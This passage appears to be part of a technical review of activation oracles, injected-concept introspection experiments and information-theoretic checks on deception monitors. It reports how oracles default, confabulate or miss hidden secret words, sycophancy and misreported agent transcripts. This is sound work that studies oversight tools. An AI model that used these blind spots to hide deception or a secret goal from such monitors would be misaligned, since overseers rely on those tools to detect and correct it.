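To build an oracle, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the target model, the one whose activations they want to read. For most of their oracles they leave the copy's own weights alone and train an adapter, a much smaller set of added weights. The oracle therefore starts out with everything the target model knows about the world. Its training set has about a million examples of three kinds:

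- In 600,000 examples, it predicts the words just before or just after the tokens that the activations came from.
- In 336,000, it answers a yes-or-no question about the text.
- In 64,000, it answers a question about the standing instructions given to the target model, such as what tone to adopt.

The oracle never receives the text itself. As a formula, adding a recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder in the prompt, in an early layer, gives

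h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Dividing v by its length ‖v‖ keeps only its direction. If h has length 10, the activations (0.03, 0.04) and (300, 400) both add (6, 8) to h, although one is 10,000 times as long as the other. Karvonen and colleagues add this vector to h because activation lengths grew as much as 100,000-fold during training when they replaced h with the recorded activation.

The rescaling lets one oracle read activations from several layers without separate calibration, but it also removes length as a possible sign of an unfamiliar input. In the image networks of Kang and colleagues, many unfamiliar inputs produced unusually short feature vectors. If a language model did the same, the formula would lengthen the short activations before the oracle received them. The rescaling also applies to differences between activations, which Karvonen and colleagues inject to find out what fine-tuning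 has changed in a model. If the fine-tuning changed almost nothing, the formula would still enlarge the tiny difference to the length of h.

### Why the oracle always has an answer

If the activations carry no information about a question, the oracle's best prediction is to give each answer a probability equal to the share of that question's training examples in which it was correct. If "no" was correct in 70% of those examples, an oracle that picks the more likely answer will say "no" whenever it gets nothing useful from the activations.

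Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that nothing in their oracle's training teaches it to express uncertainty. They suspect that some of the data even encourages guessing, because many of the questions about instructions are about details that the activations probably don't contain.

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) gave two activation oracles a single activation from the end of a short text and asked about the text's topic and details. The oracles answered at least 99.9% of the questions, but a language model that graded the answers from 0 to 1 gave the two oracles average scores of only 0.42 and 0.50.

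An oracle's default answer can depend on how the question is worded. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) measured one such default. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, and it nearly always recommended walking, although the car has to be there. Jo then recorded activations from unrelated prompts about recipes, arithmetic and other subjects, and asked an oracle, "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" Of the oracle's 23 clear answers, 19 were "drive". On activations recorded just before the model gave its recommendation about the car wash, 15 of 22 answers were "walk". With this wording, "walk" is therefore informative, but "drive" may be only the default.

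Jo also varied the question while keeping the activations the same. The activations covered the words in which the model recommended walking, so the answer should have been easy to read. The oracle gave the right answer in 11 of 16 cases when the question offered "walk or drive", in 7 when it asked what the model was recommending, and in 2 when it asked what answer the model was going to give. The study covers one model and one problem, but it shows that failing to find something with one wording does not mean it is absent from the activations.

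The order of the options may also affect the answer, as it does for models that judge text. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) guards against this by asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, with the options in both orders, and averaging the difference between the scores of the two words.

### Answers from the oracle's own knowledge

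An oracle can also fill a gap with facts from its own weights. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on an earlier kind of activation reader, trained only on questions about a model's instructions. They invented people, gave each a home country, a favourite food and other attributes, and trained a target model on biographies of these people. The reader, which never received the biographies, had to answer questions about each person from the target model's activations.

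The data came in three versions. In the first, the attributes fitted the name, so that someone with an Italian-sounding name might come from Italy. In the second, the team shuffled the attributes among the people. In the third, both the people and the attributes were made up. For comparison, the team also put the questions to an ordinary language model that had only the prompt text.

| Share of correct answers | Country | Music genre | Board game |
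|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the name: text only | 36% | 9% | 11% |
| Attributes fit the name: activation reader | 72% | 33% | 42% |
| Shuffled: text only | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Shuffled: activation reader | 3% | 6% | 1% |
| Fantasy: text only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fantasy: activation reader | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Shuffling the facts eliminated nearly all of the reader's success, although the first two rows alone would suggest that it extracts much of what the target model has learned. When it read activations from the model trained on shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones. It had apparently recovered the name from the activations and guessed the rest from what such names usually suggest.

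In a reversed version of the test, the reader was trained on fantasy biographies and then given activations from a target model that had never learned them. Its answers should all have been wrong, but between 12% and 45% were correct, depending on the attribute. Some of this was probably luck, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. An auditor relying on the reader would still have credited the target model with specific knowledge it did not have.

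More varied training appears to help somewhat. Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles for three openly available models on their own set of shuffled personas. These oracles answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with 5% for the same models without oracle training. Their oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly.

### Tests where the nearby text does not help

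An activation also contains some information about the surrounding words, and most of the oracle's training consists of predicting those words. The oracle can therefore reconstruct the text and answer from it, a shortcut known as text inversion. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, designed three tasks in which this shortcut would not work. The published oracles for Alibaba's Qwen3 models performed at or near chance on all three.

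In the first task, a model was about to answer an arithmetic problem without writing out any reasoning, and the oracle had to predict the answer. It repeatedly gave the same few numbers, and "10" and "12" came up for every problem, whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369. The team notes that the oracle may have had a constant bias towards these numbers while still ranking the correct one high, but they did not test this rigorously.

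The second task used 25 pairs of problems, each with a complete version and a version that lacked necessary information. For example, one version gave the length and width of a swimming pool, and the other gave only its floor area. The team let the model reason about both versions and collected 54 neutral fragments, such as "That means we only need to", that occurred in the reasoning about both. The oracle received the activations for each fragment once from the complete problem and once from the incomplete one. It had to decide whether information was missing and, if so, what.

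The model gave both problems the same classification in 53 of the 54 comparisons. It never identified the missing information correctly, and it reported that something was missing in 32 of the 54 complete problems (59%). Since at most one classification changed, it must also have flagged between 31 and 33 of the incomplete ones. Its sensitivity therefore roughly equalled its false-alarm rate, and its separation (d′) was about zero. Its verdict still varied between fragments, so the words of the fragment evidently influenced the answer, while the difference between the two problems hardly did.

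This result does not establish that the oracle failed to report information present in the activations. The model may not have detected that a dimension was missing, or may not have represented the gap at those words. A probe that could distinguish the two sets of activations would have shown that the information was there.

The third task concerned sycophancy, a model's tendency to adopt the user's opinion. The team chose moral questions on which Qwen3-32B switched its answer from A to B when the prompt hinted at the user's preference, and its written reasoning then justified B without mentioning the user. The oracle distinguished replies with and without a hint with an AUROC of 0.60 when given activations from the whole reply. It predicted A or B with an AUROC of 0.55 when given activations from the tokens just before the answer. A trained probe detected hints with an AUROC of 0.77, but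 the team measured this on the probe's own training data, so the figure is probably too high. The test also used only ten prompts of each kind. If each prompt contributed one reply, random scores would produce an AUROC of at least 0.60 nearly a quarter of the time.

### Information behind a default answer

Bauer and colleagues disagree with part of this assessment. They report that oracles for Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question. On a sycophancy task, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance, but ranking the same cases by the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83. They conclude that a badly placed threshold largely explains the poor results on such tasks.

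A lean toward one answer explains a low accuracy, but the 0.60 that Jakkli and colleagues reported is an AUROC. A lean lowers an AUROC only if the AUROC is computed from the yes-or-no verdicts alone. It then equals the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a model that always answers "No" scores 0.5. If the 0.60 was computed from probabilities, it must have another cause, perhaps the choice of transcripts or the number of activations supplied.

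*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) provides the most thorough evidence that a default answer can hide readable information. The study tested four oracles on target models that had each learned to give hints about one secret word without ever writing it. With 20 words, 100 prompts and three wordings of the question, each oracle faced 6,000 cases. In one test, the oracle named the word freely. In another, the researchers calculated the probability the oracle assigned to each of the 20 candidate words and took the most probable one.

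| Oracle for | Free answer correct | Best candidate correct | Best candidate correct when the free answer named no candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 40% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 39% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% | 32% |

Almost all the wrong free answers named none of the 20 words. The oracles wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing, often repeating a word from the question. In those cases, the best candidate was the right word between 32% and 48% of the time. Without the activations, no method could have been right more than 5% of the time across all the cases, because the rest of the oracle's input was the same for every secret word.

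The oracle tends to answer with generic words because its probabilities must add up to 1 over everything it might write, not just the candidate words. Suppose it gives "secret" a probability of 0.30, the right word "moon" 0.08, and every other candidate less than 0.01. Its free answer is "secret", even though "moon" is more than eight times as likely as any other candidate. Restricting the choice to the candidates excludes generic words like "secret", so the oracle answers "moon".

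The oracles' stated confidence followed the same pattern. When the researchers asked for a number from 0 to 100, the Gemma 2 oracle wrote "100" on essentially every sample, although only 22% of its answers were correct. They then calculated the probability of each of five labels, from "very low" to "very high". Across the four oracles, "very high" was almost always the most probable label, so the top label was no more useful than the number. But the probability of "very high" tended to be greater when the answer was correct, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.81.

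So a constant reply does not show that the activations contain no information, or even that the oracle has failed to extract any. This also strengthens the caveat about "10" and "12", which scoring a list of candidate numbers would test directly. However, the method requires a list of candidates. A team investigating deception can compare "yes" with "no", but an auditor searching for an unknown hidden goal has no such list.

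Further training can make an oracle report less of the information it receives. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the activations of a word-hiding model made it worse at naming the hidden word, though they had expected it to become a specialist in that model. For models that played the game cooperatively and had trained on nothing else, an ordinary oracle named the word in 94% of cases, compared with 71% for an oracle trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for one trained on a model with the same secret.

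Linear probes could still find the word in that oracle's activations, so the oracle had received the information but did not report it. One plausible reason is that traces of the secret were present throughout the oracle's training, whatever the correct answer was, so the oracle learned to ignore them. If so, adapting an oracle to a model under audit could make it miss the features that the model always has.

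### Attempts to reduce invented answers

Bauer and colleagues changed the training in four ways. They wrote new questions about the model's reasoning that its activations could plausibly answer, used text the target model had produced, supplied activations from five neighbouring layers, and doubled the strength of the injected vector. The average score on their collection of tests, where 0 is chance, rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions made the largest difference. A combined score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, and a chance-adjusted score for giving specific rather than vague answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205. The team says its oracles still frequently invent details.

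Another of their remedies, which needs no training, is to ask the oracle the same question ten times with some randomness and keep an answer only if at least eight replies agree. On the secret-word game, 94.3% of the kept answers were correct, up from 46.6% without the filter, but only 19.4% of the cases were kept. The filter discarded roughly six in ten of the correct answers.

Agreement among replies works as a filter only if wrong answers vary more than right ones. They usually do in the secret-word game. When Torrielli and colleagues used agreement among 20 replies as a measure of confidence, it separated correct from incorrect answers with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.89. But a strong default also produces agreement. An oracle that writes "10" for every arithmetic problem, even when its replies are sampled with some randomness, would pass the filter each time.

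Zhao, He and colleagues use two models. The first reconstructs the original text from an activation without access to the question, and the second answers the question from that reconstruction alone, so anyone can inspect the text behind an answer. To improve the reconstructions, they generate eight per activation, score how well each preserves the topic, the details, and the names and numbers, and train the first model to prefer those with higher scores. On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the average answer score rose from 0.46 before this preference training to 0.61 after four rounds, compared with 0.42 for an activation oracle. The same language model graded the answers and supplied part of the training signal, which may have inflated the gain.

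They also tested the method on 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, a kind of text absent from the training data, and graded the answers with fixed rules or a different model:

| Method | Invented a patient name | Correct name | Age within two years | Correct sex | Key finding recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 99% | 1% | 33% | 99% | 1% |
| Reconstruction before preference training | 6% | 0% | 49% | 96% | 11% |
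| Reconstruction after preference training | 10% | 3% | 27% | 70% | 12% |
| No text or activation | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% | 0% |

The activation oracle always produced a name, and it was almost always wrong. The reconstructions hardly ever contained the right name either, but they usually gave no name instead of a wrong one. This is a large improvement for someone who has to decide whether to believe an answer, even though it recovers almost no additional names. However, preference training made some results worse. Afterwards, answers about the patient's sex were no more accurate than those given without any text, and the share of highly repetitive reconstructions on the main test set rose from under 1% to 28%.

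### Where oracles extract real information

Oracles do better than these failures alone suggest. In Karvonen and colleagues' original tests, they matched or exceeded earlier methods for interpreting activations on all four main tasks, and on three they were the best method of any kind. They named a model's secret word in 21% of cases and recovered a hidden instruction in 59%, compared with 4% and 52% for the best earlier method that used activations. Text inversion and general knowledge cannot easily explain the oracle's success at naming the secret word, because the word never appeared in the text and the oracle had not been trained on the models that hid it.

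The results also depend on which activations the oracle receives. For Qwen3.6-27B, Torrielli and colleagues' oracle found the secret word in only 6% of cases, close to chance, with activations from halfway through the target model, but did much better with activations from three-quarters of the way through. On a task of explaining why a model was about to revise its reasoning, Bauer and colleagues raised the original oracle's average grade from 1.26 to 2.10 out of 5 by supplying the last 50 activations instead of only the final one. With 50, it did better than a language model that had the full text.

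Jakkli and colleagues had some success on tasks closer to the oracle's training. When they offered four possible reasons for a change in a model's reasoning, the oracle chose the right one in 66% of cases, compared with 47% for a language model given only the same few words of text, a difference of three questions out of 15. In another test, they added a vector for "pirate" to a model's activations at increasing strengths. At a strength of 0.15, the model's text had hardly changed and a language model reading it did not detect the shift, but the oracle's answers already reflected it. At full strength, the text became a string of fours and the oracle returned an empty reply.

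## Separating detection from a changed lean in injected-concept experiments

In the "pirate" test, an oracle read activations that researchers had altered. In a related test, researchers alter a model's activations and ask the model itself, instead of an oracle, whether it notices anything. They know the right answer on every trial because they decide when to alter the activations. But altered activations are unlike any from training, which may make the model more likely to answer "yes" to all sorts of questions.

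### What a "yes" could mean

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran the original experiment on Anthropic's Claude models. He recorded a model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about bread", subtracted the average for other words, and used the difference as a vector v for the concept. In a new conversation, he added αv to the activation h at a chosen layer, where α sets the strength. He told the model in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

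At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported an injected thought and then named the right concept on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models reported an injected thought.

If a model's log-odds of answering "yes" are the sum of its lean and the evidence, injecting a concept could change either. The injection may provide evidence that something has altered the model's state, which would be detection. Or it may shift the lean toward "yes", which would make that answer more likely whatever the question.

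Naming the concept correctly does not prove that the model detected the injection, because the vector itself makes words for the concept more likely. A model that says "yes" for any reason may then name the concept. Lindsey tested whether a tendency to mention the concept was causing the "yes" by using another version of the prompt, in which a model that detected nothing could talk about a concept of its choice. Opus 4.1 still reported a detection on 18% of 50 trials.

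### What near-certain questions can hide

To test whether the injections made Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" in general, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking it unrelated questions whose normal answer is "no". Ten were factual, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole, and ten were about the model, such as whether it can make phone calls. The injections did not increase the rate of "yes" answers.

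*Introspection or entropy* objects that this rate is a poor measure when "yes" starts out very unlikely. The table shows two changes that involve no detection. One adds 3 to the log-odds of "yes" on every question, and the other halves the log-odds, which makes the model less certain.

| Log-odds before | "Yes" before | "Yes" after adding 3 | "Yes" after halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.03% | 0.67% | 1.8% |
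| −2 | 12% | 73% | 27% |
| 0 | 50% | 95% | 50% |
| +8 | 99.97% | almost 100% | 98.2% |

Adding the same 3 changes the usual answer to a question that starts at −2 but has almost no visible effect on one that starts at −8. A control question with a near-certain answer can therefore still get a "no" even if the lean has changed a lot.

Lindsey's results are consistent with this. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, or log-odds of −3.5. Raising that rate to 20% takes a shift of about 2.1 in log-odds, or more if the true rate was lower. The same shift would raise the log-odds of a "yes" to a control question from −8 to −5.9, a rate of 0.27%, or about one answer in 370. However, if a few concepts caused most of the detections, the shifts for those concepts were much larger, and the control questions would have been more likely to reveal them.

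Lindsey also asked Opus 4.1, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment. Injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers hinted at the injected concept. That is a rise of about 1.1 in log-odds. The same rise would increase the probability of "yes" from 0.03% to 0.1% on a question where the log-odds of "yes" start at −8.

### Ambiguous questions and random noise

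In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of controls on the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept only while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed the vector and asked the model about the injection. The text of the first exchange was fixed, so the model could not infer the injection from its own words. They measured the probability of "yes" directly instead of sampling answers.

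With a plain description of the experiment, injection raised that probability from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also explained how a model could access its earlier internal states and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper, injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. In log-odds, the increase was about 0.4 with the first prompt and 4.4 with the second, so the extra text strengthened the effect of injection as well as raising the baseline to where a given shift is easier to see.

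With the same description of the experiment, the largest shifts on the team's questions were:

| Questions | Example | Largest shift in P(yes), percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Answer always "yes" or always "no" | Is the Earth a planet? | under 0.2 |
| Ambiguous | Does pineapple belong on pizza? | 8.0 |
| Confusing | Do snakes have eyelids? | 25.8 |
| Introspection | Do you detect an injected thought? | 39.1 |

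The near-certain questions provide little evidence about whether the lean changed. A shift of 4.4 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 82. If a question starts with a "yes" probability of 1 in 100,000, that shift raises it to only about 0.08%, well within the observed limit. The team reports the starting probability for its always-no questions only as roughly 0%. An appendix also plots shifts in logits, but the main argument uses probabilities.

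The ambiguous questions are better evidence against a general lean towards "yes". A shift of 4.4 would move a question from 50% to almost 99%, but these moved by at most 8 points. However, 50% was the group's average, so the group could include some near-certain "yes" answers and some near-certain "no" answers, neither of which would move much. Questions that do start at 50% also can't be used to detect a loss of certainty, because their answers are already as uncertain as possible.

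The most troubling results come from the confusing questions, whose true answer is "no" but which the model often gets wrong. In several conditions, answers to these questions shifted more than answers to the introspection questions, though not in the condition with the 39.1-point shift. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that injection may interact with the model's uncertainty.

They also replaced each concept vector with random noise of the same length. Averaged over 16 prompts, noise raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 percentage points and the concept vectors raised it by 21.1. One prompt was an exception, where noise raised it by 10.9 points and the concept vectors by 45.1. The noise result therefore rules out the size of the change as an explanation, but it is a weak test of whether the concept vectors changed the model's lean. As with probes, a random change has little effect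 for its size, whereas concept vectors come from the model's own activations and are more likely to overlap with directions that affect "yes" and "no".

The team's strongest evidence that the effect is more than a lean comes from asking the model which of nine concepts they had injected. The options appeared as a numbered list in shuffled order, so neither a lean towards "yes" nor a tendency to write the concept's name would produce the right number. Under the best prompt, predictions read from a late layer carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17, but yes-or-no detection with that prompt was at chance. Some information about the concept evidently survives and can influence a later choice, but this doesn't establish that it causes the "yes". The model also favoured some options by default. With the explanatory text in the prompt, "programming" received 43%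 of the predictions and "truth" 32%, although each was the right answer in one case in nine.

### Absurd questions in larger models

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. They put Lindsey's 20 control questions to each model, with 750 injections per question, and found no general lean towards "yes". On most questions, the models answered "yes" less than 3% of the time.

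Among the exceptions, Qwen claimed a special interest in fruits on 22.7% of trials, which may be related to its habit of naming "apple" when it guessed the injected concept wrongly. Without an injection, it had wrongly answered "yes" when asked whether household fires can destroy diamonds and whether it remembers previous conversations. With injections, it answered "yes" to these questions on 51.5% and 54.0% of trials, respectively. The researchers asked each question only once without an injection, so Qwen's initial probability of answering "yes" is unknown. If it was initially confident, the drop to about half would be a loss of certainty.

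They then wrote absurd questions worded much like the detection prompt. Without injection, Qwen always answered no when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. With injection at layer 30 and the highest strength, it answered yes on 16.3% of coherent trials. On 29% of trials at the same setting, it answered that it had hands and could feel them.

Lederman and Mahowald note that these rates are still below those for injected thoughts, which they put at 30–60% in the comparison with the cow question. In log-odds, that gap is between 0.8 and 2.0. If the log-odds of a yes started 2.0 lower on the cow question than on the detection question, the same shift would explain both rates. A lower start would make sense, since a researcher really can alter a model's activations. They suggest that the model affirms unusual claims more readily when the claims are plausible, but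 this effect may just be a difference in the starting lean.

Their measurements inside the network are harder to explain this way. They used the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into word probabilities. Even when the models denied detecting anything, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. An appendix gives far larger ratios, so the size of the increase is uncertain. But on the unrelated questions, injection left the ratio at or below its usual level in most layers. Because this comparison uses odds, a shift would be visible even when the answers are near-certain. The result is evidence against a general lean toward "yes" in these two models, but it does not exclude a lean specific to the wording of the experiment.

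At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in a different model, whose conversation it had only read, as in itself. At some early layers, it reported far fewer injections in the other model. Lederman and Mahowald first took this difference as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state. They later withdrew that interpretation because questions about Qwen itself also produced few reports when the prompt was equally long.

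### Two readings of a 0.999 correlation

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B and measured how the log-odds of its answers shifted. They asked the model about an injected thought and, with the same injections, asked it questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Across 40 combinations of layer and injection strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999.

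In its main text, the paper concludes that injection only makes "yes" more likely. An appendix reports the same correlation but concludes that the "yes" answers reflect genuine sensitivity to the injection.

A correlation alone can't distinguish detection from a changed lean. If injection shifted the control by 1, 2 and 3 and the detection question by 10, 20 and 30, the correlation would be perfect, even though the detection question shifted ten times as much. We also need the size of the difference between the two shifts, which the main text gives as −0.006 on average, with a spread of 0.033. All the points lie on the line where the shifts are equal. This supports a changed lean, at least at the strengths tested.

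The appendix attributes the same −0.006 ± 0.033 to the control question's own log-odds, this time for "Do you believe that 1+1=3?", with different layers and strengths. Identical figures from different tests suggest that one description is mistaken. Even if the appendix is right, the figure would not show that injection leaves unrelated answers unchanged, because log-odds near zero would mean that the altered model gave "yes" and "no" about equal probability for 1+1=3.

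*Introspection or confusion?* reports a similar pattern in Mistral's 22-billion-parameter model. As the injection grew stronger, the log-odds of a "yes" answer rose both when the model was asked whether a thought had been injected and when it was asked whether 1+1=3. At a medium strength the model answered "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, so comparing answers at that strength alone would have looked like detection. A reader who repeated the test on Google's Gemma 2 models found the same pattern for some concepts, but for others "yes" became more likely on the injection question while staying unlikely on the control question.

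A model whose lean has changed may still have information about the injection. Hahami and colleagues also injected a concept into one of five sentences and asked which sentence it was, so a lean towards "yes" couldn't affect the answer. Llama 8B chose correctly about 88% of the time at the best layer and strength, compared with 20% by chance. In a version with ten sentences, its accuracy averaged over all layers and strengths was only 16.8%, compared with 10% by chance.

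### When injection makes the model less certain

*Introspection or entropy* compared shifts in log-odds across 14 open models. On average, the shift was only 0.013 larger for the detection question than for the factual controls (95% confidence interval −0.138 to +0.163). Individual models varied widely, from +4.14 for a small Qwen model to −2.83 for a 32-billion-parameter one.

The starting log-odds predicted much of the shift. Injection moved confident "no" answers up and confident "yes" answers down, as in the halving column of the earlier table. Comparing shifts in log-odds is therefore not enough. If the detection question starts at −4 and the control at −8, halving both moves them by 2 and 4, so the control shifts more even though the effect is the same. That difference could hide real detection.

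Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results for Llama 3.3 70B fit this pattern. Without explanatory text in the prompt, injection raised the probability of "yes" by 50.5 percentage points. With the text, the model answered "yes" 97% of the time without injection, and the reported accuracy of 37.9% implies that injection lowered this to about 73%. If the model were detecting injections, their effect should not change direction with the prompt.

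But a loss of certainty can't raise the probability of "yes" above 50% if it starts below that. With one prompt, Qwen2.5-72B averaged 96.6% accuracy over trials with and without injection, which requires answering "yes" on at least 93% of the injection trials. That result must come from either detection or a changed lean that pushes the probability of "yes" to this question past 50%.

### What an adequate control needs

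Without injection, a control question should have the same probability of "yes" as the detection question. Adding a constant to the log-odds or halving them then changes both probabilities equally. Researchers could measure a large pool of questions without injection and keep those that match the detection question.

The prompts should also be similar in wording and length, because both affected Qwen's answers. The control question needs a known answer that the injection does not change, so asking whether pineapple belongs on pizza is a poor control if the injected concept is bread.

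Even with matched starting points, the results should be reported in log-odds. For example, if both questions start at −4.8 (0.8%), injection might move the detection question to −0.4 (40%) and the control to −1.4 (20%). The control would then account for about half of the effect in percentage points, but 3.4 of the 4.4 in log-odds, leaving 1.0 that might be detection.

One existing test nearly meets all these conditions. A participant in the discussion of *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) suggested asking about a concept other than the injected one. *Introspection or entropy* includes such a test, which asks about one concept and injects either that concept or a very different one. Both cases use identically worded questions, so the starting log-odds match exactly. None of the 14 models shifted significantly more towards "yes" when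 the concepts matched.

This counts against detection of a particular concept, but a model could still detect that something unusual had happened without identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald argue that detection works this way, since Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple" 74.8% of the time, regardless of which concept the researchers had injected. To test for that kind of detection, the control would have to ask about another unusual event, with the same starting probability and nearly the same words.

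## Telling a default verdict from an input without information

A team with 200 identical "no" verdicts on its travel transcripts has the same problem as the researchers who injected concepts. Both must find out whether the answers depend on the input and, if not, whether the input contained any evidence.

### Why the verdicts cannot settle it

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For a verdict V and the true label Y, it is

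I(V; Y) = H(V) − H(V | Y)

where H(V) is the uncertainty about the verdict, in bits, and H(V | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the label is known. Nobody is ever uncertain about a verdict that is always "no". Both terms are then zero, whatever the activations X contain.

The classifier computes a score S from the activations and a verdict from the score. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) applies a standard theorem to this kind of chain, the data-processing inequality, and sums it up as "information can only be lost by processing data". Here it gives

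I(V; Y) ≤ I(S; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

If 10 of the 200 transcripts are deceptive, the uncertainty about a transcript's label is 0.286 bits. Activations that reveal the label perfectly carry all 0.286 bits, and pure noise carries none. A constant verdict carries zero bits in both cases, so it can't show whether the activations are informative, although a verdict that carried information about the label would show that they are. The team therefore has to work backwards from the verdicts to the scores, then to the activations, and finally to the text.

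### Usable information

A reader here is anything that predicts the label from the activations or the text, such as a probe, an oracle or a judge. Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted encrypted messages. The messages reveal the enemy's plans in principle, because someone with infinite computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone else.

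Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a stated class of readers 𝒱, such as all linear probes:

I_𝒱(X → Y) = (lowest average loss without the input) − (lowest average loss with the input)

The loss is −log of the probability that the reader assigns to the correct label, and both minima are over readers in 𝒱. The first term is the loss of the optimal constant solution, which is 0.286 bits when 5% of the transcripts are deceptive. If the best linear probe has an average loss of 0.10 bits, the activations contain 0.186 bits that linear probes can use.

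The definition requires that every reader in the class be able to make the same prediction for every input. A linear probe can do this by setting its weights to zero. Usable information is therefore never negative, and it is zero if the input and the label are independent. If 𝒱 contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

The amount of usable information in an activation depends on the class of readers. Suppose two features of an activation are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a transcript is deceptive exactly when they have the same sign. Neither feature alone gives any information about the label, and no weighted sum of them does better than a constant prediction of 50%. Linear probes can therefore use 0 bits, while a reader that multiplies the features can use the full 1 bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*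 (2026) makes the same point about strongly nonlinear encodings in general.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow with processing. Decrypting a message makes it readable, and a layer of a language model can similarly make a feature detectable by a linear probe that couldn't detect it before. A probe's failure at layer 10 is therefore only weak evidence that a probe would fail at layer 20.

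The definition concerns the best reader in the class, and a deployed classifier may be far worse. If it gives every transcript a 0.1% probability of deception when 5% are deceptive, its average loss is 0.50 bits, which is 0.21 bits more than the best constant prediction of 5% would give. Even the best reader can do worse on single examples with the input than without it, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes.

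Comparing a classifier's loss with that of a constant prediction also exposes classifiers that only seem to have learned something. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small classifiers alongside a language model to keep 512 words, most of them rare, detectable in its activations. The classifiers reached a low training loss because they could always predict "absent". When Dingeto gave rare positives more weight, this shortcut stopped working, and newly trained probes detected the words with AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99.

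Xu and colleagues prove that usable information can be estimated from samples, but their guarantee is loose at the sample sizes a monitoring team can realistically collect. Their error bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ, includes the term 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N), where N is the number of examples and B limits the size of the log-probabilities. With B = 5, δ = 0.05 and N = 200, this term alone is 1.7 in natural-log units, while a yes-or-no label carries at most 0.69 units of information. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 60,000 examples, so in practice the team has to rely on how readers perform on examples they weren't trained on.

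### Inputs with known answers

The easiest useful test is to run the classifier on transcripts of the new kind for which the team already knows the correct verdict. To detect a constant "no", the test must include deceptive transcripts. Suppose the team makes 30 of them and the classifier flags none. If its sensitivity is s, the chance of this result is (1 − s)³⁰, which is below 5% when s exceeds 9.5%. The team can therefore be fairly confident that the sensitivity is below about 10%. If the classifier flagged none of 10 deceptive transcripts, the bound would be 26%, and with 100 it would be 3%.

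If the classifier flags 24 of the 30, the original verdicts become informative. At that sensitivity of 80%, a batch of 200 transcripts would rarely produce no flags if more than about 1.9% of them were deceptive. The 1.9% figure does not account for uncertainty in the sensitivity estimate.

Artificial positives can make a probe look better or worse than it is. If the team tells the agent to lie, the probe may detect the instruction, as Kumar's probes may have done, and then miss spontaneous lies. If the team edits an honest report to make it false, the probe may have nothing to detect, because the agent never intended to deceive anyone. The best controls are real cases of misreporting that the team has confirmed against the booking records, but these are the hardest to collect.

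A failed control shows that the classifier does not work on the new transcripts. It does not show whether the activations contain the information.

### Ranking within the new inputs

The team can compute an AUROC from the scores on the same labelled transcripts and some honest ones. For a language model that answers in words, the team needs a substitute for the score, such as the model's probability of "yes" or, for an oracle, its probabilities for a list of candidate answers.

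A high AUROC means only the threshold needs to change, as in the earlier examples of shifted scores. An AUROC near 0.5 means either the probe's weights don't pick up the information or the activations don't contain it. An AUROC well below 0.5 means the score is informative but reversed.

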